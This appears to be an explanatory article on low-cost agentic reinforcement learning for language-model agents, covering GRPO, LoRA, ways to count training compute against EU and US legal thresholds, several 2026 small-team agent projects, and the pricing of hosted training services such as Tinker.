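# Cheap agentic reinforcement learning and custom AI agents built outside the major labs

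## How agents are trained by reinforcement and how training compute is counted

Agentic reinforcement learning trains a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method to build AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions toward a goal, such as finding and fixing a software bug or searching the web to answer a hard question.

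Adding this training to an existing model costs far less than building a language model from scratch. Several companies publish strong models that anyone can download, so a university group or a start-up can begin with one of these and pay only for the extra training. Whoever adds the training may weaken the original developer's safeguards, on purpose or without noticing. Several legal rules on advanced AI apply only above a set amount of training computation, and a small team's extra training usually falls far below that amount.

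### Base models, open weights and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training.

Most of the training that sets a model's weights happens in pre-training, when the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training, which is all the training after that, gives the model its conversational manner, its habit of refusing harmful requests and much of its skill at reasoning and using tools. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. Post-training's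 share has grown since then.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The training data and code often stay private. With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse or cut someone off. The developer cannot monitor, block or withdraw a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

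Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model. The base model may come straight from pre-training, or its developer may already have given it extensive post-training. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce examples of good work token by token, and reinforcement learning, which has the model make its own attempts and rewards the good ones. Supervised fine-tuning needs a person or another model that can already do the task, but reinforcement learning needs only a reliable way to check the result.

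### One training step

Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The environment, which is the software setting in which the agent acts, contains a copy of the faulty program, tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, and a set of tests that fail as long as the bug is there. One step of training then goes like this:

1. The training software chooses the task and gives the model a description of it, along with a list of the tools.
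2. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, for instance a request to open a file. The environment carries out the call and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it submits a fix or reaches a length limit. This complete attempt, with every model output and tool response, is a rollout.
3. The software has the model make several rollouts of the same task from the same starting point. They differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Groups of 8 or 16 are common.
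4. A program scores each rollout. Here it runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.
5. The software compares each reward with the group's average. It then changes the parameters slightly, so that the choices made in the better rollouts become more probable and those made in the worse ones less probable.

In practice the software does this for a batch of tasks at once, and a run consists of many such steps.

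The comparison with the average is the core of a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For rollout $i$ with reward $R_i$, the group-relative advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around the mean.

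If four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the software pushes the model toward the first and last rollouts and away from the middle two with equal force. A success gets a stronger push when it is rarer. If only the first rollout had passed, the mean would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success would have had an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

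The update applies to every token the model wrote in the rollout, but usually not to the tool responses, which the model did not write. If a successful rollout includes a pointless detour, the detour gets the same advantage as the edit that fixed the bug. The difference shows only over many rollouts, because detours also appear in failed ones. Most versions of the algorithm also cap how far a single update can move the model's probabilities.

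How much a model learns from a group of rollouts depends on how mixed their results are. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with pass-or-fail rewards, the update for one task equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the contrast between its successful and failed rollouts. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts succeed, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For a group of eight, this is 0.5 when four succeed and 0.33 when one does. It is zero when all eight succeed or all eight fail, so the model learns nothing from that task.

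Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all the rollouts agree, which is a bias, but not dividing shrinks the contribution of hard tasks that the model solves only occasionally. Bay and Yearick's formulas give a task solved in one of eight rollouts 66% as much weight as one solved in half of them if the division is kept, and 44% as much if it is dropped.

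### Why the base model must sometimes succeed

Cheap training can do little when the base model rarely or never solves a task. If the model never solves it, every rollout scores 0, every reward equals the average, and there is no better attempt to move toward. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ rollouts in a group get the same score with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a 5% success rate, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no success. Groups of 64 would reduce that to about 4%, but each would take eight times as many rollouts.

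Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, ran into this problem with small models. Their agents had to plan trips within a budget and other constraints, using six search tools in a simulated travel agency. They started with open-weight models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before further training, the two smaller models solved none of the test tasks and the largest solved 0.1%. At that rate, more than 99% of groups of eight would have contained only failures.

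So the team first had a much stronger open-weight model attempt 5,000 tasks, kept 1,198 fully successful rollouts and fine-tuned the three small models on them. Their success rates rose to 6.9%, 12.2% and 19.7%, which was high enough for reinforcement learning to work. Reinforcement learning on 1,000 further tasks then raised the rates to 34.9%, 49.9% and 62.8%, with the best scoring scheme for each model size.

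When Wu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy, medium and hard tasks, it reached 49.9%, but it reached only 25.9% when they trained it on hard tasks alone. Partial credit is another remedy, because an attempt that meets four out of five constraints can then score higher than one that meets two, even though neither is fully correct.

Tasks that are too easy waste effort in the same way. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that only about 20% of tasks gave any learning signal in the tool-use training they examined. When they skipped tasks that the model had just solved in every rollout, and updated the model only on the most contrasting rollouts from the remaining tasks, training reached comparable performance 1.7 times faster in one setting and 2.6 times faster in another.

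Reinforcement of this kind mostly makes a model reliable at things it can already do occasionally, so a small team depends heavily on the quality of the model it downloads. A better base model succeeds on more of the hard tasks from the start, which gives the training more successes to reinforce, at no cost to the team.

### LoRA: training a small part of the model

Even a short run can need a lot of hardware if it changes every parameter. For each parameter being trained, the software must store its value, the latest correction to it and usually some running averages of past corrections. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of the storage for corrections and averages by keeping the original parameters fixed and training a small set of added ones.

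A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix $W$ that it adapts, LoRA uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

and trains only $B$ and $A$ (implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant). If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. $B$ can then have 4,096 rows and just 16 columns, and $A$ 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is as large as $W$, but together they contain only about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The 16 is the rank, and whoever runs the training chooses it. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so at the beginning the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model.

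Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021). On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the method cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file of added parameters could be as small as 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. A single computer can therefore keep one base model in memory and serve many customers' small add-ons from it.

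In reinforcement learning, LoRA seems to lose little or no quality compared with full fine-tuning, at least in mathematics. *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning when models learned to solve maths problems by reinforcement, even at rank 1. The proposed explanation is that a pass-or-fail reward carries only about one bit of information per rollout. In one experiment the model made 32 attempts at each of roughly 10,000 problems, which comes to 320,000 bits at most, while a rank-1 LoRA for that model had 3 million parameters. The argument isn't specific to mathematics, so it should also hold for agents that earn one reward at the end of a long task, but Thinking Machines did not test any. LoRA does fall behind full fine-tuning on very large sets of training examples.

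### Two ways to count compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform. Researchers usually estimate the total in one of two ways.

The first method is to count tokens. When a model reads or writes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so generating text takes about $2N$ FLOP per token for a model with $N$ parameters. Training takes about $6N$ per token. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide for programmers, divides this into $2N$ for running the model forward and $4N$ for working backward from the result. Half of the backward work traces the error through the layers, and the other half calculates the correction to each parameter. LoRA skips nearly all of the corrections, so training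 with it takes slightly more than $4N$ per token.

$N$ should include only active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for any one token, so $N$ is about 3 billion. The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which can be significant in long rollouts.

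The other way is to count hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts utilisation at 30 to 50% for large training runs. An H100, a common AI chip from Nvidia, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, renting one for an hour provides about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP.

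The travel-planning agent, which has 7 billion parameters, allows a rough comparison of the two ways of counting compute. Wu and colleagues went through 1,000 tasks five times, with eight rollouts per task each time, for a total of 40,000 rollouts. If these were about as long as the example rollouts, at some 10,000 tokens each, the model read or wrote 400 million tokens. At $2N$ FLOP per token for generation and $6N$ for training, the total is about $2.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The same run took 368 GPU-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. With a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, about seven times as much.

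Longer rollouts may explain part of the gap, since rollouts could run to 30,000 tokens. The rest probably comes from the utilisation figure, which describes large, steady training runs. Agent training often leaves chips idle while tools respond or the last few rollouts finish. Anyone applying the hardware formula to agent training should therefore measure utilisation rather than use the standard figure.

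Both estimates are tiny compared with the compute used to train the base model. Alibaba trained that generation of models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which takes nearly $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for a model with 7 billion parameters. By the higher estimate, reinforcement learning added about 1/5,000 of that amount.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Lawmakers want to place the heaviest duties on the most capable models, but they cannot measure a model's capability before it exists. They use compute instead because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an auditor can check the figure afterwards.

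The result still depends on what a developer has to include. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, accepts both methods of counting if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Providers should generally include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate unpublished synthetic training text, even for samples the provider discarded. The annex does not mention rollouts, but the same reasoning would seem to cover them, including those from groups that taught the model nothing. Providers may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of separate models that only supply scores.

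Three figures matter most. The last column converts each into hours on a single H100 at 40% utilisation.

| Threshold | Where it applies | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | European Union: marks a model as general-purpose if it can also generate language, images or video | about 70,000 |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | European Union: the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which brings extra safety duties | about 7 million |
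| $10^{26}$ FLOP | United States: California's 2025 law on frontier models, and before it President Biden's 2023 executive order, no longer in force | about 70 million |

The two European figures come from the European Commission's summary of its guidelines and from the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act.

When someone fine-tunes a downloaded model, the training compute total depends heavily on whether it includes the base model's pre-training. The travel-planning agent exceeds the $10^{23}$ threshold if Alibaba's pre-training is counted. The reinforcement learning that Wu and colleagues added used at most 1/600 of that amount. European and American rules treat the base model's compute differently.

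## Tool-using agents trained by small teams

In 2026 several teams trained tool-using agents for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars per run. They started from open-weight models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. This section describes four of these projects.

Snorkel AI's *How Tool Discipline Let a 4B Model Outsmart a 235B Giant* (2026) describes a finance agent that the company developed with the rLLM team at the University of California, Berkeley. Snorkel sells training data and environments, and the rLLM team maintains free software for agentic reinforcement learning. Nvidia's *PivotRL* (2026) presents a cheaper way to do this kind of training. In *SERA* (2026), Shen, Tormoen and colleagues at Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, built a coding agent without reinforcement learning. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), Wang, An and colleagues, mostly at Chinese universities,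 trained agents for mathematics and other tasks.

Both coding agents were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes make the failing tests pass without breaking others.

| Agent | Base model | Training and cost | Score before and after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance agent (company's own account) | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 8 H100s for 21 hours, under $500 | about doubled, to 59.7% on Snorkel's finance benchmark | Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters: 51.4% |
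| Nvidia's coding agent (company's own account) | Qwen3, 30 billion | about 5.5 times less rollout time than full reinforcement learning | 19.1% to 32.7% on SWE-bench Verified | imitation of the same examples: 37.4% |
| SERA (developers' account, with public code and data) | Qwen3, 32 billion | 960 H100-hours, about $2,000, to overtake earlier open agents; more for the best version | 24.4% to 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified | best earlier agent trained by reinforcement from the same model: 42.2% |
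| Mathematics agent (university researchers' account) | Qwen3, 8 billion | 4 A800s for 50 hours | 51.3% to 58.4% on a 2025 competition | GPT-5: 65.5% |

### The finance agent

The finance agent answers questions about American companies' annual reports. It can look up tables, query them in the database language SQL, and do arithmetic. During training, other language models checked its answers, and the developers saved money by using OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano model for the simpler checks.

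According to ZenML's summary of the project, *Using RL to Make a 4B Parameter Model Outperform a 235B Parameter* (2026), the run took 21 hours. On eight chips, that is 168 GPU-hours. H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, renting the chips would cost about $460, so the stated total of under $500 is plausible.

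The agent did best when it trained only on questions about a single table, scoring 66.3% on the team's internal test. Adding questions that combine several tables lowered the score to 61.6%, and moving from single tables to several in stages gave 64.8%. Snorkel AI attributes the result to the small model learning to inspect a table before querying it and to try again after an error, whereas large general models often invent column names or ignore constraints. Another possible reason is that a model this small would fail most of the harder questions and so learn little from them.

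The agent came close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 60.6% on the same benchmark according to rLLM. But Snorkel built both the benchmark and the training environment, and the small model had trained with these tools on similar questions. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that a few hundred dollars of training on one set of tools can help a model more than having 50 times as many parameters.

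### Practising single turns

Full agentic reinforcement learning is expensive partly because each update needs complete rollouts. A coding rollout can contain dozens of turns, where a turn is one model output such as a tool call, and the environment has to respond to every one of them. Nvidia's method, PivotRL, avoids most of this by starting from demonstrations, which are recorded attempts by a more capable agent:

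1. The software cuts each demonstration at every turn, which gives a large set of half-finished tasks.
2. At each cut, the base model tries the next action several times, and a checking program scores every try. The software keeps only the turns at which some tries succeed and others fail.
3. Training then runs on those turns alone. The model produces one action instead of a whole rollout, and the update compares the actions within a group, as in GRPO.

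The checking program accepts any action that does the same job as the demonstrated one, such as a search query in different words. Selecting turns matters because 71% of randomly chosen turns on coding and customer-service tasks gave no learning signal, as all the tries had the same result. On the customer-service test, the full method scored 63.8%. It scored 59.7% without the selection of turns, and 57.3% when the program also required an exact match with the demonstration.

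On SWE-bench Verified, PivotRL needed about a quarter as many turns as full reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy. Nvidia has since used it to train a much larger model, Nemotron-3-Super. That model's score on the same test rose from 12.9% to 61.3% during the stage that included PivotRL, but the stage also included other kinds of reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from PivotRL.

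A small team could copy the method, but it would need good demonstrations and a checking program for its own field.

### Learning from generated examples

SERA learned entirely by supervised fine-tuning on examples that a stronger open-weight model had produced. The usual way to make such examples is to plant a bug in a working program, have the stronger model fix it and run tests to confirm the fix. This requires a working test set-up for every program. Shen and colleagues found a way to do without tests:

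1. They give the stronger model, called the teacher, a randomly chosen function from a working program and tell it that there is a bug nearby. Usually there is no such bug, but the teacher finds something to improve, often unclear code or documentation.
2. The teacher writes a description of its change, in the style of a request that a programmer might receive.
3. Starting again from the original program, the teacher sees only this description and tries to make the same change.
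4. The software compares the two changes line by line.

If $P_1$ is the set of lines in the first change and $P_2$ the set in the second, the overlap is

$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

Keeping only examples with a high overlap, which were assumed more likely to be correct, made no significant difference in tests with up to 7,400 examples. Models trained on unchecked attempts did about as well as models trained on perfect matches. Shen and colleagues suggest that at this stage a model mainly learns to find its way around a program and turn an intention into an edit, which even a wrong attempt can teach. They expect correctness to matter more once a model has those skills.

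When the team removed the teacher's written reasoning from the examples and left only the tool calls, the score fell from 41% to 23%. Companies with closed models often hide their models' reasoning, which makes open-weight models more useful as teachers.

The $2,000 figure is the cost of outperforming earlier agents whose code and data are public, at $2 per H100-hour. The version that scored 49.5% learned from about 25,000 examples generated by a larger teacher model, GLM-4.6 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Even at the smaller teacher's 18.7 cents per example, that many would cost about $4,700.

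### Whether reinforcement is needed

In coding, imitation learning has done better than reinforcement learning for less money. Other teams had earlier used reinforcement learning to train two coding agents, SkyRL-Agent and DeepSWE, from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These scored 39.4% and 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and Shen and colleagues put their training costs at $9,202 and $18,360. SERA, which learned by imitation, reached SkyRL-Agent's score for an estimated $352.

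That comparison mixes different training data with different methods. Nvidia's experiments are cleaner, because the base model, the tasks and the demonstrations were the same for both methods. Imitation won on coding there too, with 37.4% against 32.7%. PivotRL won on the other three kinds of task:

| Test | Untrained | Imitation | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 44.4% | 58.4% | 63.8% |
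| Working in a computer terminal | 5.4% | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| Difficult web research | 2.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

Imitation also damaged unrelated abilities. Across eight tests of skills such as mathematics, science and translation, it lowered the model's score by an average of 9.8 points, while PivotRL left the average almost unchanged. The worst loss followed training on terminal tasks, when the score on a mathematics competition fell from 86% to 22% with imitation but only to 83% with PivotRL. Reinforcement tends to disturb other abilities less because it shifts probability among actions that the model itself produces, whereas imitation pulls the model toward text that another model wrote.

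A teacher model also roughly limits how well its student can perform. SERA came close to the smaller of its two teachers, GLM-4.5-Air, which scored 50.5%, but stayed well below GLM-4.6, which scored 60.8%. Z.ai had trained both teachers with reinforcement learning, so SERA avoided that cost partly because another developer had already paid it. Shen and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve the most capable models, which have no better model to imitate.

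Imitation is therefore the sensible first step for a small team if an open-weight model can already do the task well. Reinforcement learning is worth its extra cost when no such model exists, or when the agent has to keep its other skills. The two also work well in sequence, as they did for Wu and colleagues' travel-planning agent.

### The price of 200 GPU-hours

Wang and colleagues' mathematics agent is a useful example for estimating cost because its training details are public. The agent solves competition problems by writing and running short Python programs. When a program fails, the error message stays in the text that the model reads before its next step. In a separate household simulation, the researchers found that such messages make later steps less likely to succeed.

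They therefore added a second training signal, the share of tool calls that ran without error. The software calculates a separate advantage for this signal and gives it the same weight as the usual advantage for a correct answer. The model can then still learn from a group in which no rollout reaches the correct answer. The agent's score rose from 51.3% to 58.4%, compared with 55.1% when it was trained with the correct-answer signal alone.

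Each run took about 50 hours on four A800s, a version of Nvidia's A100 made for the Chinese market. That is 200 GPU-hours. With a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second and 30% utilisation, the compute is

$$200 \times 3{,}600 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 0.3 \approx 6.7 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This estimate is probably too high. The run had 40 steps, each with 64 problems and 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of 40,960 rollouts of at most 16,384 tokens each. Even if every rollout had reached that limit, counting tokens would give only about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, unless the software also generated rollouts that it discarded.

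The run's rental cost depends on which listed price is used. *GPU rental prices*, from overfeed.news, lists A800s at about $0.47 an hour in mid-November 2026. At that price the run would cost $94, but the figure comes from only two offers on Vast.ai, a marketplace for spare computers. Prices for the nearly identical A100 are a safer guide. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives list prices of $1.35 to $1.38 an hour for the A100, and at the higher rate the run would cost $276.

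The table shows how far this run is from the legal thresholds and what it would cost to reach each one on the same chips at $1.38 an hour.

| Threshold | Share that the run reached | Rent to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 1/1,500 | about $410,000 |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 1/150,000 | about $41 million |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 1/1.5 million | about $410 million |

The more expensive projects are also below all three thresholds. At 30% utilisation, SERA's 960 H100-hours come to about $10^{21}$ FLOP, which is 1% of the lowest threshold, $10^{23}$. DeepSWE's 9,180 hours come to about 10% of it. A well-funded start-up could afford to cross that threshold with its own training.

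### Why the cost has fallen

Agents like these could become cheaper if computing gets cheaper, training needs fewer operations, or the free base models improve. Cheaper computing doesn't explain what happened in 2026, because the price of renting computing power rose.

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis quoted by Akash Network, a computing marketplace. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand for Anthropic's models, growing use of open models, and AI companies spending newly raised money on chips. Between August and October, the cloud company Runpod raised its H100 price from $3.29 to $3.99, IntuitionLabs found. H100 prices rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises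 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Prices rose most steeply for the newest chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) compares median advertised prices in October 2024 and November 2026. The median rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024 and from $1.35 to $1.60 for the group that includes the A100 and H100. For older chips, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. A team can still save by choosing an H100 over an A100. At Mills's prices, the H100 costs twice as much per hour but has more than three times the peak speed, so each operation can cost over a third less.

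Better methods have clearly made training more efficient. PivotRL reached the same coding accuracy with a quarter of the turns, and Liu and colleagues' selection of tasks also sped up training. SERA's estimated saving is larger, at 26 times compared with SkyRL-Agent, but part of it comes from learning from a better free model. The method reached 30.0% from about 4,800 examples with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher, and 38.5% from about the same number with GLM-4.5-Air.

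Base models have also improved. When Tim Dettmers, a co-author of SERA, started working on coding agents in 2024, an open model with 8 billion parameters solved almost none of the SWE-bench problems. It often miscopied function names, so its tool calls failed. Dettmers recalls that after the release of Qwen3 in 2025, open models made mostly correct tool calls, and training data became the main obstacle.

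In a more controlled comparison from Microsoft, Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues (2026) gave two generations of Alibaba's models the same reinforcement learning on tasks that involve many online tools (*Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*). The older model, with 7 billion parameters, improved from 2.33 to 3.18 out of 10. The newer one, with only 4 billion parameters, started at 2.73 and reached 3.87.

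A newer base model does not always improve results. Shen and colleagues trained two generations of Qwen on SWE-smith, an older set of coding examples. The older model scored 32.6% and the newer one about 25%, perhaps because SWE-smith's makers had tuned the examples to the older model.

No study has followed one task over several years and measured separately each cause of the fall in training costs. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the main causes were better methods and better open-weight models, since they lowered the cost of a given result while GPU rental prices were rising. A small team's costs therefore also depend on decisions by the few companies that release strong open-weight models.

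### What the budgets leave out

Published training costs usually cover one successful run. Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of model in each of three environments, with three versions of the reward, and ran the household experiments three times. Based on the hardware and run times they report, this took about 4,700 GPU-hours, or $6,500 at $1.38 an hour. That is 24 times the cost of the single mathematics run, not counting failed attempts or tuning.

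Training can fail to improve a model even when the software works. In the household simulation, 180 GPU-hours of ordinary training on task success left the 8-billion-parameter model at 31.2%, compared with 31.4% at the start. When training also included a signal for valid tool calls, the model reached 41.2%, and the gain held up in all three repeats.

SERA's development took much longer than its final run. Dettmers describes a team of five with 32 GPUs, and later 96, that tried and dropped two other approaches before SERA. Running 32 GPUs half the time for six months would use about 70,000 GPU-hours, more than 70 times the 960 on which the $2,000 figure is based. Ai2 has published the code and over 200,000 examples, so teams that start now can reuse the method and skip most of this development work.

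The finance agent's cost per run excludes the environment, which Snorkel supplied, and the test questions, which Snorkel had experts write. Gupta and colleagues generated over 1,000 tasks and kept 304 after using a 1-trillion-parameter model to check which were feasible. They also had GPT-5 write a scoring guide for each task. Small agents like these depend on larger models for tasks, examples or grades, and sometimes for all three.

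The engineering is getting easier. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, released a software library that handles rollouts, training and evaluation. They used it to train an agent that searches legal contracts, and its accuracy on unseen contracts rose from 60% to 69%. Tinker and other hosted reinforcement learning services also manage the chips. Teams still need good tasks and a reliable way to score them.

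### How far the skills reach

A good score on one benchmark may not carry over to another on the same subject. With the same training, the finance agent answered 59.7% of the questions on Snorkel's main finance benchmark but only 26.6% on the company's Finance Reasoning benchmark, according to the model's description in *FinQA Overview*.

SERA is sensitive to much smaller changes. It learned with one set of tools, and its performance drops significantly if another program presents them in a slightly different format. The agent may then get stuck in a loop, such as repeatedly checking an edit it has already made. When the developers used it inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, it kept trying to call a "submit" tool that exists only in its training environment. They evaluated it only on SWE-bench, so its wider coding ability is uncertain.

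Small differences between scores also mean little. Shen and colleagues repeated their evaluations and found that results for the same method typically varied by 1.2 points, and sometimes by 3. They estimate that three repeats are too few to reliably detect a 1-point improvement. Wang and colleagues' result comes from a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so their agent's 7-point gain means it solved about two more.

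Comparisons with larger models can also mislead when the larger model does not always use the tools it is given. GPT-5 scored 65.5% on the mathematics test, only 7 points above the trained agent, but that figure includes attempts in which GPT-5 never used the Python tool. Its success rate when it did use the tool was about 85%, calculated from the results Wang and colleagues report. The same calculation gives 63% for the small model before training. Much of the apparent closeness between GPT-5 and the trained agent therefore comes from how GPT-5 behaved in an unfamiliar set-up.

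Microsoft's 4-billion-parameter agent, trained with the full method, scored 4.15 out of 10, close to the 4.38 scored by Kimi K2 Thinking, a 1-trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both scores are low, so the result is stronger evidence that the tasks were hard for both models than that the small model had caught up. Kimi K2 Thinking had also received no training on these tools.

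The gap is wider on tests of general research skill. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight A800 GPUs to search the web, read files and run code. The model's score on GAIA, a set of questions that require several such steps, rose from 21.4% to 43.7%. Closed systems from OpenAI and Anthropic dating from 2025 scored between 67% and 71%.

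That is true of nearly all the closed models in these comparisons, and the leading ones at the end of 2026 are several generations newer. When SERA came out in January, Dettmers acknowledged, "A 32 billion model will not give you frontier performance right now." Such a model offers good performance on a particular job, at a low running cost and on the owner's computers. Larger budgets and larger open models can give better results, as they did for Cursor with Composer, a coding agent built on an open Chinese model.

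## Tinker and other services that rent out reinforcement learning

Several companies sell reinforcement learning as an online service, so a small team does not have to rent chips and keep them running itself. These companies charge for the tokens or chip time that a run uses. Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind *LoRA Without Regret*, launched its service, Tinker, in October 2025. According to the company's *Tinker*, anyone has been able to sign up since December 2025.

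### Who does what

The customer writes a program that controls the training, and Thinking Machines runs the model on its own chips. Four commands connect the two, as the company explains in Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). In agentic reinforcement learning, they work like this:

1. With "sample", the model writes its rollouts, while the customer's program carries out the tool calls.
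2. The customer's program scores the rollouts. It then calls "forward_backward", which calculates how each trained parameter should change.
3. "optim_step" makes the change.
4. "save_state" stores the training progress so that the run can resume later.

The customer controls the environment, the reward and the choice of algorithm. Older fine-tuning services usually asked customers to upload data and did the rest. VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines first official product is here* quotes OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy's estimate that Tinker's users keep about 90% of the control over the algorithm and avoid about 90% of the trouble with infrastructure.

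AI agents can also do some of the customer's work. In an example from the company, its model Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in 4 hours and 17 minutes, for $426. Inkling wrote the evaluation, prepared the data, compared training plans and corrected errors. The Qwen model's prediction error on new data fell by about 15%, according to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report.

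### What a run costs

In mid-November 2026, Tinker offered more than 20 models, ranging from 4 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists separate prices for text the model reads ("prefill"), writes ("sample") and trains on ("train"). Re-reading text costs much less because the service caches the earlier calculations.

Tinker offers the Qwen3 model that Wang and colleagues used for their mathematics run of 40,960 rollouts. Suppose each rollout contains 8,000 tokens: 500 for the problem, 7,000 that the model generates over four turns, and 500 for tool responses. At every turn after the first, the model also processes the earlier text again, which adds up to 12,500 cached tokens per rollout.

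| Charge | Tokens per rollout | Price per million | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading new text | 1,000 | $0.195 | $8 |
| Re-reading cached text | 12,500 | $0.039 | $20 |
| Writing | 7,000 | $0.60 | $172 |
| Training | 8,000 | $0.44 | $144 |
| Total | | | $344 |

That compares with about $276 for rented A100s. Which option is cheaper depends on rollout length, because Tinker's bill would roughly double if every rollout reached the run's length limit. The customer would still pay for the computers that run the environment.

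The same number of tokens costs far more on a larger model:

| Model | Parameters (active) | Writing, per million | Training, per million | Cost of the example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion (8 billion) | $0.60 | $0.44 | $344 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion (5 billion) | $0.84 | $0.737 | $530 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion (17 billion) | $1.00 | $1.50 | $806 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion (40 billion) | $12.15 | $14.58 | about $8,800 |
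| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | $25.00 | $32.00 | about $18,500 |

A customer with $18,500 and no chips can give Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, thousands of practice attempts. By the token-counting method, this training would take about $2.7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, less than 1/300 of the lowest European threshold.

A better base model can also need fewer training steps. In the company's test on investment analysis, Inkling 2 Small matched its predecessor's 200-step result after 75 steps of reinforcement learning, 智东西 reports. The new model also costs slightly less per training token.

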